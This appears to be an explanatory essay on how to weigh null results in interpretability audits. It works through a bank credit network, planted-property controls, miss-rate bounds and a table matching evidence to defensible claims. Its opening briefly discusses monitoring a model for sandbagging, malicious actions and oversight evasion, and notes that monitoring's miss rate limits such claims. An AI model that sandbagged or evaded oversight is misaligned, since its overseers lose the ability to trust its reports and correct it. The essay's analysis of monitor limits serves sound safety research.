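The passage lacks an estimate of how often the autoencoder would find such a feature if the model had it. Suppose its sensitivity were 0.6, about the share of London boroughs for which features were found in Claude 3 Sonnet, and its false positive rate were 5 per cent. A null result would then lower the probability that the model has the feature only from 50 to about 30 per cent. The verbal descriptions also need controls. The prompt in this session mentioned rewards, so it would help to know how often the descriptions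 mention graders in sessions where nothing suggests one.

Anthropic uses similar wording in its system card for Claude Opus 5, where monitoring "surfaced no instances of sandbagging, malicious actions, or oversight evasion". (Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability.) This wording covers only what monitoring found, and concluding that the model never did these things would also require knowing the monitor's miss rate.

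### A worked audit

Suppose the training record for the bank's network shows 50 per cent dropout in the second hidden layer and none in the first. Each layer has 1,024 neurons. The auditor wants to know whether the network has learned to represent the applicant's sex, and initially thinks yes and no are equally likely.

The auditor first trains a classifier to predict sex from the application form. It reaches an AUC of 0.72, mostly from working hours, so any network that uses working hours will separate women from men to some extent. The auditor therefore decides to look for neurons that distinguish women from men among applicants with the same working hours, and sets all the thresholds before seeing the results.

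The network is small, so the auditor can train 20 copies with the same dropout to serve as positive controls. Each copy has an extra output that predicts one property the form doesn't ask for, such as whether the applicant has children. This output takes its input from the last hidden layer, so the earlier layers must carry the property too. The auditor adjusts the training to make these outputs only moderately accurate, because a network that learned applicants' sex as a by-product would probably represent it weakly. Another 20 copies with random weights serve as negative controls.

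None of the searches finds sex, and none gives a positive result for more than one of the 20 random networks, so the auditor assumes a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. To be cautious, the last column uses the upper bound on each miss rate:

| Search | Planted properties found | Upper bound on miss rate | Chance left that the network has learned sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons, second layer | 5 of 20 | 90% | 49% |
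| Single neurons, first layer | 12 of 20 | 61% | 39% |
| Linear probe, second layer | 20 of 20 | 14% | 13% |
| Non-linear probe, second layer | 19 of 20 | 22% | 19% |
| Brief fine-tuning to predict sex | 18 of 20 | 28% | 23% |

The auditor began with the second layer, where the neuron search barely changed the odds that the layer lacks the concept. The search missed 15 properties that the layer was shown to carry. The linear probe found all 15, so most properties in this layer are encoded jointly across neurons. Dropout may be the reason, since the neuron search did better in the layer without it.

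The controls don't justify multiplying the factors from all five searches, which would reduce the chance to 0.6 per cent. Together, the searches missed none of the 20 planted properties, so the upper bound on their combined miss rate is still 14 per cent. The remaining chance is therefore roughly 13 to 15 per cent, depending on how many false positives the five searches produce in total. To lower the bound to 5 per cent, the auditor would have to plant 59 properties and find them all.

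The auditor also examines the scores. Women score 9 points lower than men on average, but only 1 point lower than men with the same working hours and income. The network can disadvantage women through their working hours without representing their sex, so even a perfect search for the concept would not have settled whether the scores are fair. The auditor reports:

> Among applicants with the same working hours, five searches found no sign that the network represents sex. Together, the searches found all 20 properties planted in copies of the network, so they probably miss fewer than 14 per cent of properties represented about as strongly, though they may miss weaker ones. The network represents working hours, and women score 9 points lower on average, mostly because of differences in working hours and income.

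Joshi and colleagues mainly match positive findings to the claims they support, but null results should be matched to claims in the same way. None of the evidence below supports the unqualified sentence "the network lacks the concept".

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| A neuron search finds nothing, and the auditor ran no controls | "No neuron in this layer passed the threshold on these examples." |
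| A neuron search finds nothing, and found 5 of 20 matched controls | "No neuron passed the threshold, but this search misses most concepts of this kind." |
| A linear probe finds nothing, and found 20 of 20 matched controls | "A probe that probably misses fewer than 14 per cent of similar concepts did not find this one." |
| An autoencoder has no feature for the concept | "This autoencoder did not learn a feature for the concept." |
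| The trained network scores no higher than random ones | "We found no evidence that training made the concept easier to read." |
| Ablating a group of neurons changes nothing | "On these inputs, the network can produce this output without these neurons." |
| Erasing linear information about the concept from every layer changes nothing | "On these inputs, this output does not rely on linearly readable information about the concept." |
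| Behavioural tests find nothing | "The model did not show the behaviour in the situations we tested." |
| The model learns the concept no faster than models trained on filtered data | "Within this amount of fine-tuning, we found no sign that the model already had the concept." |
| Several different searches find nothing, and together found every matched control | "Searches that found all 20 similar concepts found no sign of this one." |
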